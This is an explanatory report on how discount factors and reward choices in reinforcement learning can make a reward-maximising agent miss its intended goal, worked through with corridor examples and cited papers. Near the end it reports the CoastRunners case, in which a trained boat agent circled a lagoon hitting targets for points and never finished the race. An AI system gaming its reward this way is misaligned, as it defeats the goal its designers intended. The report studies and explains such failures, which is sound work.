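# How the discount factor and the size of rewards can make a reinforcement-learning agent miss its goal

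## What do rewards, the discount factor and the performance criterion each say about a task?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning algorithm searches for a way of acting that makes the sum of the rewards large. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The designer usually has a goal that can be stated without mentioning rewards, such as getting a robot to a certain place. Whether an agent that maximises discounted reward also achieves that goal depends on γ and on the rewards the designer has chosen.

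### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts at position 0 in a corridor with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, and a door at position 5. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) uses a corridor of this shape. The robot's position is the *state*, which in general means everything the agent needs to know to choose what to do. The *actions* are one step left and one step right; at position 0, a wall blocks the step left and the robot stays where it is. A *policy* is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, such as "always go right". For now, the *reward* is 1 for the move that brings the robot to the door and 0 for every other move.

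The run ends at the door. A run that ends is called an *episode*, and the state that ends it is a *terminal state*. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) treats a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of 0 each time. The same infinite sum then covers both runs that stop and runs that do not. A *goal-reaching task* is one whose purpose is to reach one of a set of goal states, after which the run ends.

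The *return* of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

A robot that always goes right reaches the door on its fifth move, so four factors of γ apply to its reward. With γ = 0.9 its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. In general a goal reward of 1 on the T-th move is worth γᵀ⁻¹ at the start. (Some authors attach the reward to the state and not to the move, and get γᵀ; the extra factor is the same for every policy and leaves their order alone.)

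Suppose the floor is slippery, so that each step right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The number of moves, and therefore the return, now varies from run to run. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, which is the average over all the runs the policy could produce, weighted by how likely each is. The value of "always go right" is about 0.58 on the slippery floor, compared with 0.656 on the dry one.

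### What γ stands for

γ can be read as a time scale. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) works out that an agent collecting a reward of 1 on every step for ever would then have a return of 10. Without discounting, it would get the same return from ten such steps, which is why 1/(1−γ) is often called the effective horizon. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the discounted problem as a "softened" version of one that lasts a fixed number of steps. At γ = 0.9, 35 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond the first ten steps. The length of the horizon in seconds depends on how often the agent acts. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an agent that acts every tenth of a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon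 of twenty steps, or two seconds.

The discount factor can also describe the risk that a run ends early. If the run ends with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the robot does, then the robot collects the reward on move t with probability γᵗ⁻¹, because it must first survive t−1 steps. The expected *undiscounted* sum of rewards is then R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, which equals the discounted return when there is no such risk. For the robot on the dry floor, 0.656 is the probability that it is still running when it comes to take its fifth move. A run that can end only in this way lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which is the same horizon as before.

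*Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) adds two more readings, in which γ is an interest rate or simply a mathematical trick for keeping an infinite sum bounded. Which reading fits depends on the task. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) separates environments that have discounting built in from those to which the designer adds it. Discounting is built in when money loses value with delay, at an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, or when a machine may fail at any moment. Even for the machine, a single γ can fit poorly, because it makes the danger equal in all states and for all actions, whereas a real robot is more likely to fail on a staircase than on a level floor. The corridor has no hazard and no interest, so its γ is artificial in Dewanto and Gallagher's sense. It is part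 of the solution method, and changing or removing it would not change the task.

### Why algorithms discount

The oldest reason for adding an artificial γ is that undiscounted sums may grow without limit. An agent that earns 1 per step forever has an infinite return, and so does one that earns 1 every other step, so comparing their returns can't show which is better. With γ below 1 and rewards no larger than some bound, no return can exceed the bound divided by 1−γ. Georgiev and colleagues find this argument unconvincing for tasks with a goal. If the run ends at the goal and costs stop there, the undiscounted total is finite for any policy that reaches it. They call the discounted sum "a kind of mathematical hack" that dates back to Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming. They grant that it might suit unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but in robotics they regard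 it as a large departure from the cost that matters.

A stronger reason to use γ is computational. The best attainable value of a state is the largest value, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the best value of the next state. In Bellman's method, we start with any guess for the values, put it into the right-hand side of this equation, and use the result as the next guess. In the dry corridor, with all guesses at 0 and γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives position 4 the value 1, and the second gives position 3 the value 0.9. After five sweeps, position 0 has the value 0.656 and the values stop changing.

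Such updates converge in every finite task with γ below 1, because each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. An update with this property is called a contraction. At γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps are enough to cut any initial error to a hundredth of its size, while guaranteeing the same reduction at γ = 0.99 takes 459. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the corresponding update for the long-run average reward, which doesn't use γ, is not a contraction, and its basic form is not guaranteed to converge.

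Discounting also gives the robot a higher return for reaching the door sooner. A robot that bumps into the wall once before setting off arrives on the sixth move and gets a return of 0.590, compared with 0.656 for the direct route. With γ = 1 and a reward only at the door, both routes would give a return of 1, as would wandering for an hour before reaching the door.

Discounting also makes value estimates less noisy. An agent that does not know its environment has to estimate values from sampled runs, and the effects of chance accumulate over a run. Giving late rewards small weights reduces the effect of that noise on the estimate. Dewanto and Gallagher describe the trade-off for policy-gradient methods, which estimate how the return would change if the policy changed slightly. The variance of the estimate grows with 1/(1−γ), while its bias shrinks. They also bound the error from ignoring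 everything after a given step. With rewards of at most 1, cutting a run off after 66 steps at γ = 0.9 changes the return by no more than 0.01. At γ = 0.99, the same accuracy takes 917 steps.

### The designer's measure and the algorithm's

These reasons, except perhaps the one about haste, are reasons why discounting makes the problem easier to solve. None of them shows that the discounted return is what the designer wants. It helps to distinguish the *performance criterion*, the measure by which the designer judges a policy, from the *training objective*, the quantity the learning algorithm maximises, which here is usually the expected discounted return.

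In the corridor, the designer can choose among several criteria, which give different numbers for the same policy. On the slippery floor, "always go right" scores 1 if the criterion is the probability of ever reaching the door, 0.94 if it is the probability of reaching it within eight moves, 6.25 if it is the average number of moves, and 0.58 if it is the value at γ = 0.9. Georgiev and colleagues make a similar distinction when they test learning algorithms on mazes. They check whether the algorithm found a path to the goal, whether that path had the lowest cost, and whether the algorithm had the right cost for every state in the maze. An algorithm may pass one of these tests and fail another.

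Van Seijen and colleagues formalize this distinction by writing F for the performance criterion and Fₗ for the training objective (they call these the "performance metric" and "learning metric"). By default, F is the expected undiscounted sum of rewards up to a time limit of h steps, and Fₗ is the expected sum of rewards discounted by γ over an endless run. Their example is the 2015 work of Mnih and colleagues on Atari video games, which reported plain game scores under a limit of five minutes per game.

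The agent is trained on the endless discounted sum instead of F because the discounted sum always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, a kind of policy that is considerably easier to learn. F has a time limit, so a policy that is optimal for F may also need to know how much time remains. Dewanto and Gallagher mention basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is a good idea only in the final seconds. With the discounted sum as a substitute, γ becomes one more setting to tune until the agent does well on F.

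The stand-in can cost something, and van Seijen and colleagues define how much. Let π* be the policy that is best by the performance criterion and πₗ* the policy that is best by the training objective. The *metric gap* is

Δ = F(π*) − F(πₗ*),

the performance the designer loses by using the best policy for the training objective in place of the best policy for the criterion. It cannot be negative, since by definition nothing beats π* on F. Suppose F is the probability of reaching a goal, some policy reaches it in every run, and the policy with the highest discounted return reaches it in seven runs out of ten. The metric gap is then 0.3. Both policies in the formula are ideal ones, so bad luck in exploration or a weak learning algorithm has no part in it; an agent that learned perfectly would still lose the 0.3. The gap depends on γ, and one should not assume that it always shrinks as γ rises,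 for van Seijen and colleagues built tasks on which a lower γ narrows it.

### Writing a goal as a reward

The designer controls the rewards as well as γ. The reward hypothesis is the belief that one can express goals through rewards, but it doesn't specify which rewards to use. For the goal "reach the door", there are three common choices.

So far, the corridor has had an *arrival bonus*, a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and 0 before that. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) calls this the goal-reward representation and contrasts it with an action-penalty representation, which gives the agent a *step cost*, a penalty on every move until it arrives. Santana gives an example of each, +100 for finding a goal and −1 per time step in a maze. Planning research traditionally minimises cost and reinforcement learning maximises reward, but the two differ only in sign. Georgiev and colleagues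 prove that multiplying all costs by −1 leaves the optimal policies unchanged, for both discounted and undiscounted sums. They think a cost should be money or a physical quantity such as time or energy, not a number adjusted until the robot does what someone wants.

The remaining answer is a *staying reward*, for tasks in which the run continues after the agent reaches the goal. The agent gets 1 for every step it spends at the goal. In Santana's example, it gets +1 each time it chooses to stay where there is food. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) start from this encoding in *SUN*, a method for choosing which places an agent should explore. They note that it becomes an arrival bonus if reaching the goal ends the run.

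For an agent that arrives on the T-th move, and in the last case stays there, the returns are these:

| Encoding | Reward | Return | Dry corridor (T = 5, γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival bonus | 1 on the T-th move | γᵀ⁻¹ | 0.656 |
| Step cost | −1 on each move up to and including the T-th | −(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) | −4.095 |
| Staying reward | 1 on the T-th move and every move after it | γᵀ⁻¹/(1−γ) | 6.561 |

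*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) works out the same step-cost formula for a robot on an endless line of positions.

For a fixed γ below 1, each of the three returns can be computed from the others. Dividing the arrival-bonus return by 1−γ gives the staying-reward return. Multiplying the arrival-bonus return by γ/(1−γ) and subtracting 1/(1−γ) gives the step-cost return, which at γ = 0.9 is 9 × 0.6561 − 10, or −4.095. Both operations preserve the order of returns and of expected returns, so all three encodings rank policies in the same order, provided that nothing else in the environment carries a reward, every step costs the same, and an agent with a staying reward does not leave the goal again. But a given difference in arrival time changes the return nine times as much under the step cost as under the arrival bonus when γ = 0.9, and 99 times as much when γ = 0.99.

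They share the expected value of γᵀ⁻¹, and Yang and colleagues prove that this value gives a lower bound on one natural performance criterion, the probability of arriving in time. Runs that arrive by move n add at most their own probability to the value, and later runs add at most γⁿ. The probability of arriving by move n is therefore at least the value minus γⁿ. This bound is loose for the slippery corridor with γ = 0.9 and n = 20. It guarantees a probability of only 0.46, although the robot is almost certain to be at the door by then.

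## Why can reaching the goal score almost the same as never reaching it?

The arrival bonus, the step cost and the staying reward all give a robot that walks to the door a higher return than one that never gets there, but the difference can be extremely small. At γ = 0.1, a policy that earns a reward of 1 on its tenth move has a value of 0.000000001, and a policy that never earns it has a value of 0. The *value gap* is this difference in expected discounted return between a policy that reaches the goal and one that does not.

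### The size of the gap

Suppose that every move has its intended effect, that the goal is T moves away, and that only the goal carries a reward. An arrival bonus of R is then worth Rγᵀ⁻¹ to the arriving policy and nothing to the other, so

value gap (arrival bonus) = Rγᵀ⁻¹.

For R = 1 the gap takes these values:

| Move on which the agent arrives | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
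| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.000000001 | 0.002 | 0.387 | 0.914 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁹⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.00003 | 0.370 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹⁹⁹ | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁰¹ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00004 |

Some of these numbers are too small for single precision, the 32-bit format that neural networks commonly use. Its smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so it stores 10⁻⁹⁹ as zero. In a program that uses single precision, arriving on the hundredth move at γ = 0.1 has exactly the same value as never arriving.

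For γ near 1, the gap depends mainly on how the number of moves to the goal, T, compares with the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). Ten moves at γ = 0.9 and a hundred moves at γ = 0.99 both equal one horizon, and both give a gap a little under 0.4. Each additional horizon reduces the gap to slightly more than a third of its previous size. At γ = 0.99, a goal 1,000 moves away is ten horizons away, and the gap is about 0.00004.

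These figures are easier to picture if γ is read as the chance of surviving each step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses this reading, under which a small γ can leave the process little chance of reaching the target before it stops. At γ = 0.5, an agent that needs ten moves must first survive nine steps, and the probability of that is 1 in 512, shown as 0.002 in the table.

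Letting the agent collect the goal reward repeatedly barely widens the gap between reaching the goal and never reaching it when γ is small. *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards* (2018) describes a task in which an agent can collect a reward r every two steps. Doing this for ever is worth r + γ²r + γ⁴r + …, or r/(1−γ²), and every step of distance from the reward multiplies that value by γ. At γ = 0.9, the gap is 5.3 times as large as it would be with a single reward, whatever the distance. At γ = 0.1, it is only 1 per cent larger, so a goal ten moves away is still worth almost nothing.

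Under a step cost, neither policy has a return of zero. A policy that never arrives pays c on every move for ever, and its return is −c/(1−γ). Subtracting this from the arriving policy's return, −c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ), gives

value gap (step cost) = cγᵀ/(1−γ).

This is the discounted sum of all the costs from move T+1 onwards, which the arriving policy avoids. For a goal ten moves away and c = 1:

| γ | Cost of never arriving | Cost of arriving | Value gap | Gap as a share of the cost of never arriving |
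|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.111 | 1.111 | 0.00000000011 | 0.0000000001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.998 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.51 | 3.49 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.56 | 90.4 | 0.904 |

At γ = 0.1, the two policies' total step costs differ by about one part in ten billion, because almost all of each total comes from the first few moves, when both policies incur the step cost. When c = R, the step cost produces a larger gap between the policies than the bonus does if γ is above 0.5, and a smaller one if γ is below 0.5.

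### Absolute and relative gaps

The absolute gap depends on the unit of reward, so doubling c doubles it. Dividing the gap by the magnitude of the never-arriving policy's score removes the unit and gives the relative gap in the last column, γᵀ. With the arrival bonus, by contrast, a policy that never arrives scores zero, so the gap is 100 per cent of the arriving policy's value, however far away the goal is and however small γ is (as long as it is not 0).

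The difference matters when a computer stores the values, because single precision keeps only about seven significant digits. It can store 0.000000001 and 0 as different numbers, but it stores the two step-cost totals at γ = 0.1 as the same number. At γ = 0.9 and c = 1, the totals for arriving and never arriving become identical in single precision once the goal is about 160 moves away. A bonus of 1 does not round to zero until the goal is nearly 1,000 moves away.

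In *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025) invert these formulas to estimate the number of steps d to a goal from an agent's value estimate V. Their agents are trained to reach whatever goal a user specifies. With a reward of 1 at the goal, V = γᵈ, so d is the base-γ logarithm of V. The exponent is d rather than d−1 because they count from the goal state. With a penalty of 1 per step, d is the base-γ logarithm of 1 + (1−γ)V. When the goal is far away, (1−γ)V is very close to −1, so the sum is close to zero and a slight error in V can make it zero or negative. They clip their estimates to prevent negative and infinite distances.

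They also checked whether the distances were consistent, since going from A to C directly should never take longer than going through B. Among nearby states, the estimates broke this rule by an average of 0.002 to 3.1 steps, depending on the learning algorithm. Over all triples of states, the average was between 575 and 588 steps. Rounding may not be the cause, because estimation errors also accumulate over long distances, but the formula is most sensitive to error when the goal is far away.

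The same distinction applies to a single action. The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions in a state, and van Seijen and colleagues divide it by the value of the best action to get a relative gap. In a corridor at γ = 0.95, *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* reports absolute action gaps of 0.0024 for a goal reward and 0.0485 for a step penalty, which is twenty times as large. The relative gap is larger for the goal reward. If the goal is 50 moves away, wasting one move changes the return by 5 per cent under the goal reward and by only 0.4 per cent under the step penalty. Which encoding has the larger gap therefore depends on whether the gap is absolute or relative.

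### A tiny gap still ranks arrival first

All these gaps are positive. When moves always have their intended effect and only reaching the goal is rewarded, a policy that arrives on move T has a return of Rγᵀ⁻¹, and one that never arrives has a return of 0. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, Rγᵀ⁻¹ is above zero and falls as T rises, so every policy that arrives beats every policy that doesn't, and faster arrival is better. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (2024) relies on this property in a deterministic setting with a reward of 1 for the move into the goal, where a policy with a higher value in a state needs fewer steps from there. A constant step cost ranks policies in the same order.

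Everyone agrees that a discount factor of γ = 0 is myopic. Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, asks how small a nonzero one must be to count as myopic too. A *Blackwell optimal* policy is optimal for every discount factor between some threshold and one, and Denis calls a discount factor myopic if it is below the lowest such threshold. In a deterministic task with one goal and no other rewards, the shortest route is optimal for every γ between 0 and 1, so even 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is not myopic by this definition. It still ranks the shortest route first, though it would be hopeless in practice for other reasons.

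At γ = 0 the ranking does break down. Only the next reward counts, and an agent two or more moves from the goal has a return of 0 whatever it does. This is a true tie, and the agent might as well bump into the wall for ever. One move from the goal, the bonus still makes the right action best. (A step cost that also applies to the final move leaves a tie even there, because the next move costs c in any case.)

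The ranking argument implies that if a robot's moves are reliable and only the goal gives a reward, the robot should choose the shortest route at γ = 0.99 just as it should at γ = 0.1. Lowering γ increases the proportion of the return that the robot loses with each move of delay, but it does not change which route is best. This qualifies the common explanation that a small γ encourages short routes. *Dive into Deep Learning*, a textbook by Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2021), gives that explanation for a robot crossing a grid, on the grounds that a small γ gives a reward at step 1,000 the weight γ¹⁰⁰⁰. The textbook's grid also contains traps, and its robot may not move as intended, so γ can affect the choice of route there.

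When moves can fail, the value of a policy under the bonus is R times the average of γᵀ⁻¹, counting runs that never arrive as zero. A policy that sometimes arrives therefore still scores higher than one that never does, for any γ above 0. But a policy that always arrives no longer necessarily scores higher than one that only sometimes arrives.

### When a small gap does harm

A gap of 10⁻⁹ is thus harmless if the agent computes values exactly and the task has no other rewards, penalties or risks. If it has one that outweighs the gap, the agent may miss the goal. Denis gives the example of a small reward that the agent can collect for ever without leaving its starting place, and Georgiev and colleagues increase the penalty for moving as the robot nears the goal. Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, add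 traps such as staircases. They show that with discounting, the plan with the highest expected return may fail to reach a goal that the robot could have reached, whether the robot is rewarded at the goal or penalised for each step.

Imperfect learning can also make an agent miss its goal, even when good policies have higher values than bad ones. Some algorithms guarantee only that the policy they return has a value within ε of the best, and Denis points out that the values of good and bad policies may differ by less than ε. With a bonus of 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, a policy that never moves satisfies the guarantee whenever the goal is 67 or more moves away.

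Finally, a person may mistake the return for a measure of success. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares two measures of how easily an agent can reach a state: the highest attainable probability of ever reaching it, and the highest attainable average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps taken to reach it. The paper proves that the second measure approaches the first as γ tends to 1. When γ is below 1, the average equals the probability of arriving multiplied by the average discount over the runs that arrive, so a low average can result from rare arrivals, slow arrivals or both. With an arrival bonus of 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy that always arrives on its hundredth move has an average return of about 0.37, and so does a policy that arrives on its first move in 37 per cent of runs and never arrives in the rest.

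Averaging over starting positions can hide failure more thoroughly. Suppose a corridor has 100 equally likely starting positions, from 1 to 100 moves from the door. Moves are reliable, the arrival bonus is 1 and γ = 0.9. A robot that always goes to the door has an average return of 0.1000. A second robot goes to the door from the nearest 50 positions and walks the wrong way from the rest. Its average return is 0.0995, although it fails in half of its runs. A third robot that succeeds only from the nearest 22 positions still gets 90 per cent of the best possible return. Someone who watched only the average return during training would probably conclude that the second robot had almost solved the task, but a count of arrivals would reveal its failures.

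## When does the best discounted policy leave the goal out?

The robot that went to the door from only half of its starting positions scored slightly less than the robot that always went there. In other tasks, a policy that misses the goal scores higher under the training objective than one that reaches it. This is called a *ranking reversal*. More training does not help then, because the best discounted policy itself misses the goal. Reversals can occur when the penalty for each move grows on the way to the goal, when the agent can collect a small reward forever somewhere else, or when a short route carries a risk of never reaching the goal.

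### Costs that rise on the way

Until now every move in the corridor has cost the same. Georgiev and colleagues instead charge x+1 for a move from position x, in either direction, so the first step towards the door costs 1 and the last costs 5. Walking from position 0 to the door costs 1+2+3+4+5 = 15, after which the robot pays nothing. It can also push against the wall at position 0 for ever, at a cost of 1 per move. Without discounting, this second policy has an infinite cost and the robot should obviously walk. With discounting, the two costs are

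walking: 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

staying: 1/(1−γ).

| γ | Cost of walking to the door | Cost of staying at the wall | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 2 | staying |
| 0.9 | 11.43 | 10 | staying |
| 0.95 | 13.11 | 20 | walking |
| 0.99 | 14.60 | 100 | walking |
| 1 | 15 | infinite | walking |

Georgiev and colleagues give the inequality but don't solve it. They write the discount factor as α and use γ for something else. The two costs are equal at γ ≈ 0.916, where γ is the discount factor as in the rest of this report, and staying has the lower cost for every γ between 0 and that value.

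A move-by-move comparison of the two policies shows where the reversal comes from. Both robots receive a penalty of 1 on the first move. On the next four moves, the walking robot's penalty is larger than that of the robot at the wall by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and from the sixth move on it is smaller by 1 each time. Without discounting, those later reductions would add up without limit and outweigh the extra penalties. At γ = 0.9, the reductions total only 5.90 and the extra penalties total 7.33, so the robot at the wall has the higher return.

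The best policy at γ = 0.9 still walks to the door from positions 2, 3 and 4, because the robot has already passed the part of the corridor with low penalties and would incur more penalties getting back to it. From position 1, it turns round and goes back to the wall, because the total discounted penalty is 11 for doing so and 11.585 for walking to the door. A designer who tested this robot only from the half of the corridor near the door would see it succeed every time.

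In a longer corridor, γ must be higher for the robot to go to the door. If the door is ten moves away and the moves carry penalties of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, the robot stays at the wall for every γ below about 0.979.

The corridor illustrates a general proposition. Georgiev and colleagues consider any task with reliable moves in which one policy reaches the goal at a finite cost and another goes round a loop that avoids the goal. They prove that there are positive costs and a discount factor for which the best discounted policy never arrives. The proof compares two totals. If one trip round the loop takes N moves and has a discounted cost of c, then going round for ever costs

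c + γᴺc + γ²ᴺc + … = c/(1−γᴺ).

If this is less than the discounted cost of the lowest-cost route to the goal, the best policy must contain a loop, and its undiscounted cost is infinite. At the wall in the corridor, N = 1 and c = 1.

The proposition shows only that such costs exist, and a given task may not have them. With a constant step cost and reliable moves, for example, the loop always costs more than the route. The best discounted policy can leave the goal out when the loop has a low cost compared with the moves on the way to the goal. This might happen to a robot whose cost is the energy it uses and which has to climb a slope that gets steeper towards the top.

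Georgiev and colleagues reject the "more optimistic interpretation" that the designer only has to choose γ carefully. They compare discounting to the potential functions used in motion planning, artificial landscapes in which a robot moves downhill towards its goal and may get stuck in a hollow on the way. A large enough bonus for reaching the goal would restore the right order of policies without changing γ.

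### A small reward that never runs out

The robot at the wall avoids an expense. An agent may also stay away from the goal because it earns something elsewhere. In the task that Denis studies, the agent can remain at its starting place and collect a small reward r on every move, or walk D steps without any reward to a place where it can collect a larger reward R on every move. The small reward near the start is a *distracting reward*. Staying is worth r/(1−γ). Walking delays the first R until move D+1, so it is worth γᴰR/(1−γ). The factor 1/(1−γ) cancels, and the goal wins only if

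γᴰ > r/R, which means γ > (r/R)^(1/D).

The table gives the value that γ must exceed.

| Steps to the goal (D) | r/R = 0.0001 | r/R = 0.01 | r/R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.398 | 0.631 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.9993 |

When the goal is far away, the size of the distracting reward has little effect on the threshold for γ. At 1,000 steps, making that reward a hundred times smaller lowers the threshold only from 0.995 to 0.991. Denis observes that researchers most often set γ around 0.9 and typically give no reason for the choice. At γ = 0.9, if the distraction is worth 1 per cent of the goal reward, the best discounted policy leaves the goal out once it is 44 or more steps away. In the long run, the agent then earns a hundredth of the reward per move that it could have earned.

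A designer who knows r, R and D can compute the threshold and choose a γ above it. Denis proves that knowing only two of them guarantees nothing. Whatever γ the designer picks, there is a task that agrees with the two known numbers and in which the best policy stays where it is. Suppose the designer picks γ = 0.99:

- If r is 0.01 and R is 1 but D is unknown, the goal may be 459 steps away, and 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just below 0.01.
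- If R is 1 and D is 100 but r is unknown, r may be 0.37, and 0.99¹⁰⁰ is only 0.366.
- If r is 0.01 and D is 100 but R is unknown, R may be 0.027, which is more than twice r but too little to justify the walk.

(For an unknown D, Denis's printed proof subtracts two logarithms where the inequality requires dividing them. The result still holds, since γᴰ falls below any fixed ratio once D is large enough.)

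Limits on the three numbers are enough to choose a safe γ, even without exact values. If r is at most 1 per cent of R and the goal is at most 100 steps away, any γ above 0.955 is safe. Designers usually choose the rewards themselves, so D is the most likely unknown. If moves are reliable, D is smaller than the number of states, but in a task with a million states that limit means using a γ above 0.999995. Trying several values of γ may not help much either. Denis points out that the range of good values shrinks towards zero as the distance grows. At 1,000 steps and r/R = 0.01, it covers less than half a per cent of the interval from 0 to 1.

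He suggests that an agent might first learn r, R and D and then choose γ, but he leaves the method to future work. Even a γ above the threshold may not be enough in practice, since a learning algorithm in his experiments still settled on the distraction when γ was just above it.

### A goal that pays only once

Denis's agent goes on collecting R after it arrives, and this is why a γ close enough to one always favours the goal in his task. In a goal-reaching task the run ends on arrival, so the agent gets R once, on move T. Staying is still worth r/(1−γ). Going to the goal is therefore better only if

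(1−γ)γᵀ⁻¹ > r/R.

The left-hand side is small when γ is low, because the goal reward comes late. It is also small when γ is close to one, because an endless series of small rewards adds up to more than any single reward. For r/R = 0.01 and T = 10, the best policy goes to the goal only if γ lies between about 0.68 and 0.989. If an engineer saw the agent collecting small rewards instead of going to the goal at γ = 0.99 and raised γ to 0.999, the small rewards would become even more attractive relative to the goal.

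For some rewards, no γ leads the agent to the goal. The left-hand side is largest at γ = 1−1/T. For a goal on the tenth move, that is γ = 0.9, where the left-hand side is 0.039, so a distraction worth more than 3.9 per cent of the bonus keeps this agent from the goal at every discount factor. For a goal on the hundredth move, the limit is 0.37 per cent.

The difference between these two kinds of task is relevant to an example that Denis takes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company trained on the game. Most people would say that the purpose of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found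 an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it did not finish the race.

In OpenAI's account, circling earned more points than anyone can get by completing the course in the normal way, and on average 20 per cent more than human players got. The agent therefore had no larger reward at the end of the race to undervalue. These scores do not support Denis's suggestion that the circling can be seen as the effect of too low a γ in a task with a distracting reward. On that reading, the agent circled because a larger reward at the end was too far away to affect its choice, and a higher γ would have led it to complete the course.

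As γ approaches one, the discounted score of a finite game approaches its undiscounted score, and circling has a higher undiscounted score than any normal finish. A γ close enough to one solves the problem in Denis's own task, but here circling would still have scored higher. OpenAI reports neither the discount factor nor when the points came in, so racing may have had the higher discounted score at some intermediate γ, but only because of how the points happened to be timed. Denis grants that circling was the optimal policy for the task as the researchers had encoded it, and that it looked pathological only because they wanted the boat to win the race.

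DeepMind (2020) attributes the problem to the rewards. It describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide an agent along the way, that changed the optimal policy to going in circles. This explanation fits the scores better, although the points were the game's own scoring system, not a hint added to a reward for finishing. The remedies OpenAI proposes also leave γ unchanged: learning from human demonstrations, having people evaluate the agent's runs, and inferring a more sensible reward from many similar games.

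### Short routes that may fail

In the tasks so far the agent knew exactly where each move would take it. Suppose now that a robot can take a short route past the top of a staircase. With probability p it gets past and reaches the door on move T, and otherwise it falls down the stairs and never arrives. A detour takes k moves longer and always works. With an arrival bonus of 1, the short route is worth pγᵀ⁻¹ and the detour γᵀ⁺ᵏ⁻¹, so the short route has the higher value whenever

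p > γᵏ.

For p = 0.5 and k = 10, the robot takes the gamble at every γ below about 0.933. The condition does not depend on the distance T, so the robot takes the same gamble whether the door is near or far. If the detour can also fail, and succeeds with probability q, the condition becomes p/q > γᵏ.

The inequality also gives the risk that the best policy will accept for a given saving of time. Compared with a safe detour, the short route remains the better choice as long as its probability of failure is below 1−γᵏ:

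| Moves saved (k) | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 9.5% |

To save ten moves, a robot with γ = 0.99 should accept a risk of almost one in ten of ending up at the bottom of the stairs, even though many designers would consider that discount factor far-sighted.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what γ stands for. If the robot really has a 10 per cent chance of breaking down after every move, a long detour is dangerous too. With T = 5, p = 0.5 and k = 10, its overall chance of reaching the door is 0.33 by the short route and 0.23 by the detour, so it should take the short route. If γ = 0.9 is only part of the solution method, the robot's actual chances are 0.5 by the short route and 1 by the detour, and the discounted figures are not probabilities. Taking the short route then makes it fail half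 the time when it could always succeed.

Koenig (1997) gives a small example of such a reversal in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*. One plan reaches the goal at a cost of 1 with probability one half and otherwise runs forever, while a second plan always reaches the goal at a cost of 3. Koenig scores a run by starting at 1 and halving it once for each unit of cost, so the unreliable plan averages 0.25 and the reliable one 0.125.

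Koenig proves that discounting an arrival bonus amounts to using an exponential utility function. In decision theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the decision-maker wants it, and the decision-maker chooses the option with the highest average utility. A run that arrives on move n has a discounted reward of γⁿ⁻¹. If every move costs 1, its total cost is n, and an exponential utility function gives it the utility γⁿ. The two numbers differ only by the constant factor γ, and a run that never arrives gets 0 under both measures, so they rank all policies in the same order.

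The function γⁿ is convex, falling steeply at first and then flattening out. A convex utility function makes a decision-maker seek risk. At γ = 0.9, arriving on move 11 for certain is worth 0.349. An even chance of arriving on move 1 or move 21 has the same average arrival time but is worth 0.561, because the gain from being ten moves early is much larger than the loss from being ten moves late. Since no run can score below 0, never arriving is hardly worse than arriving very late.

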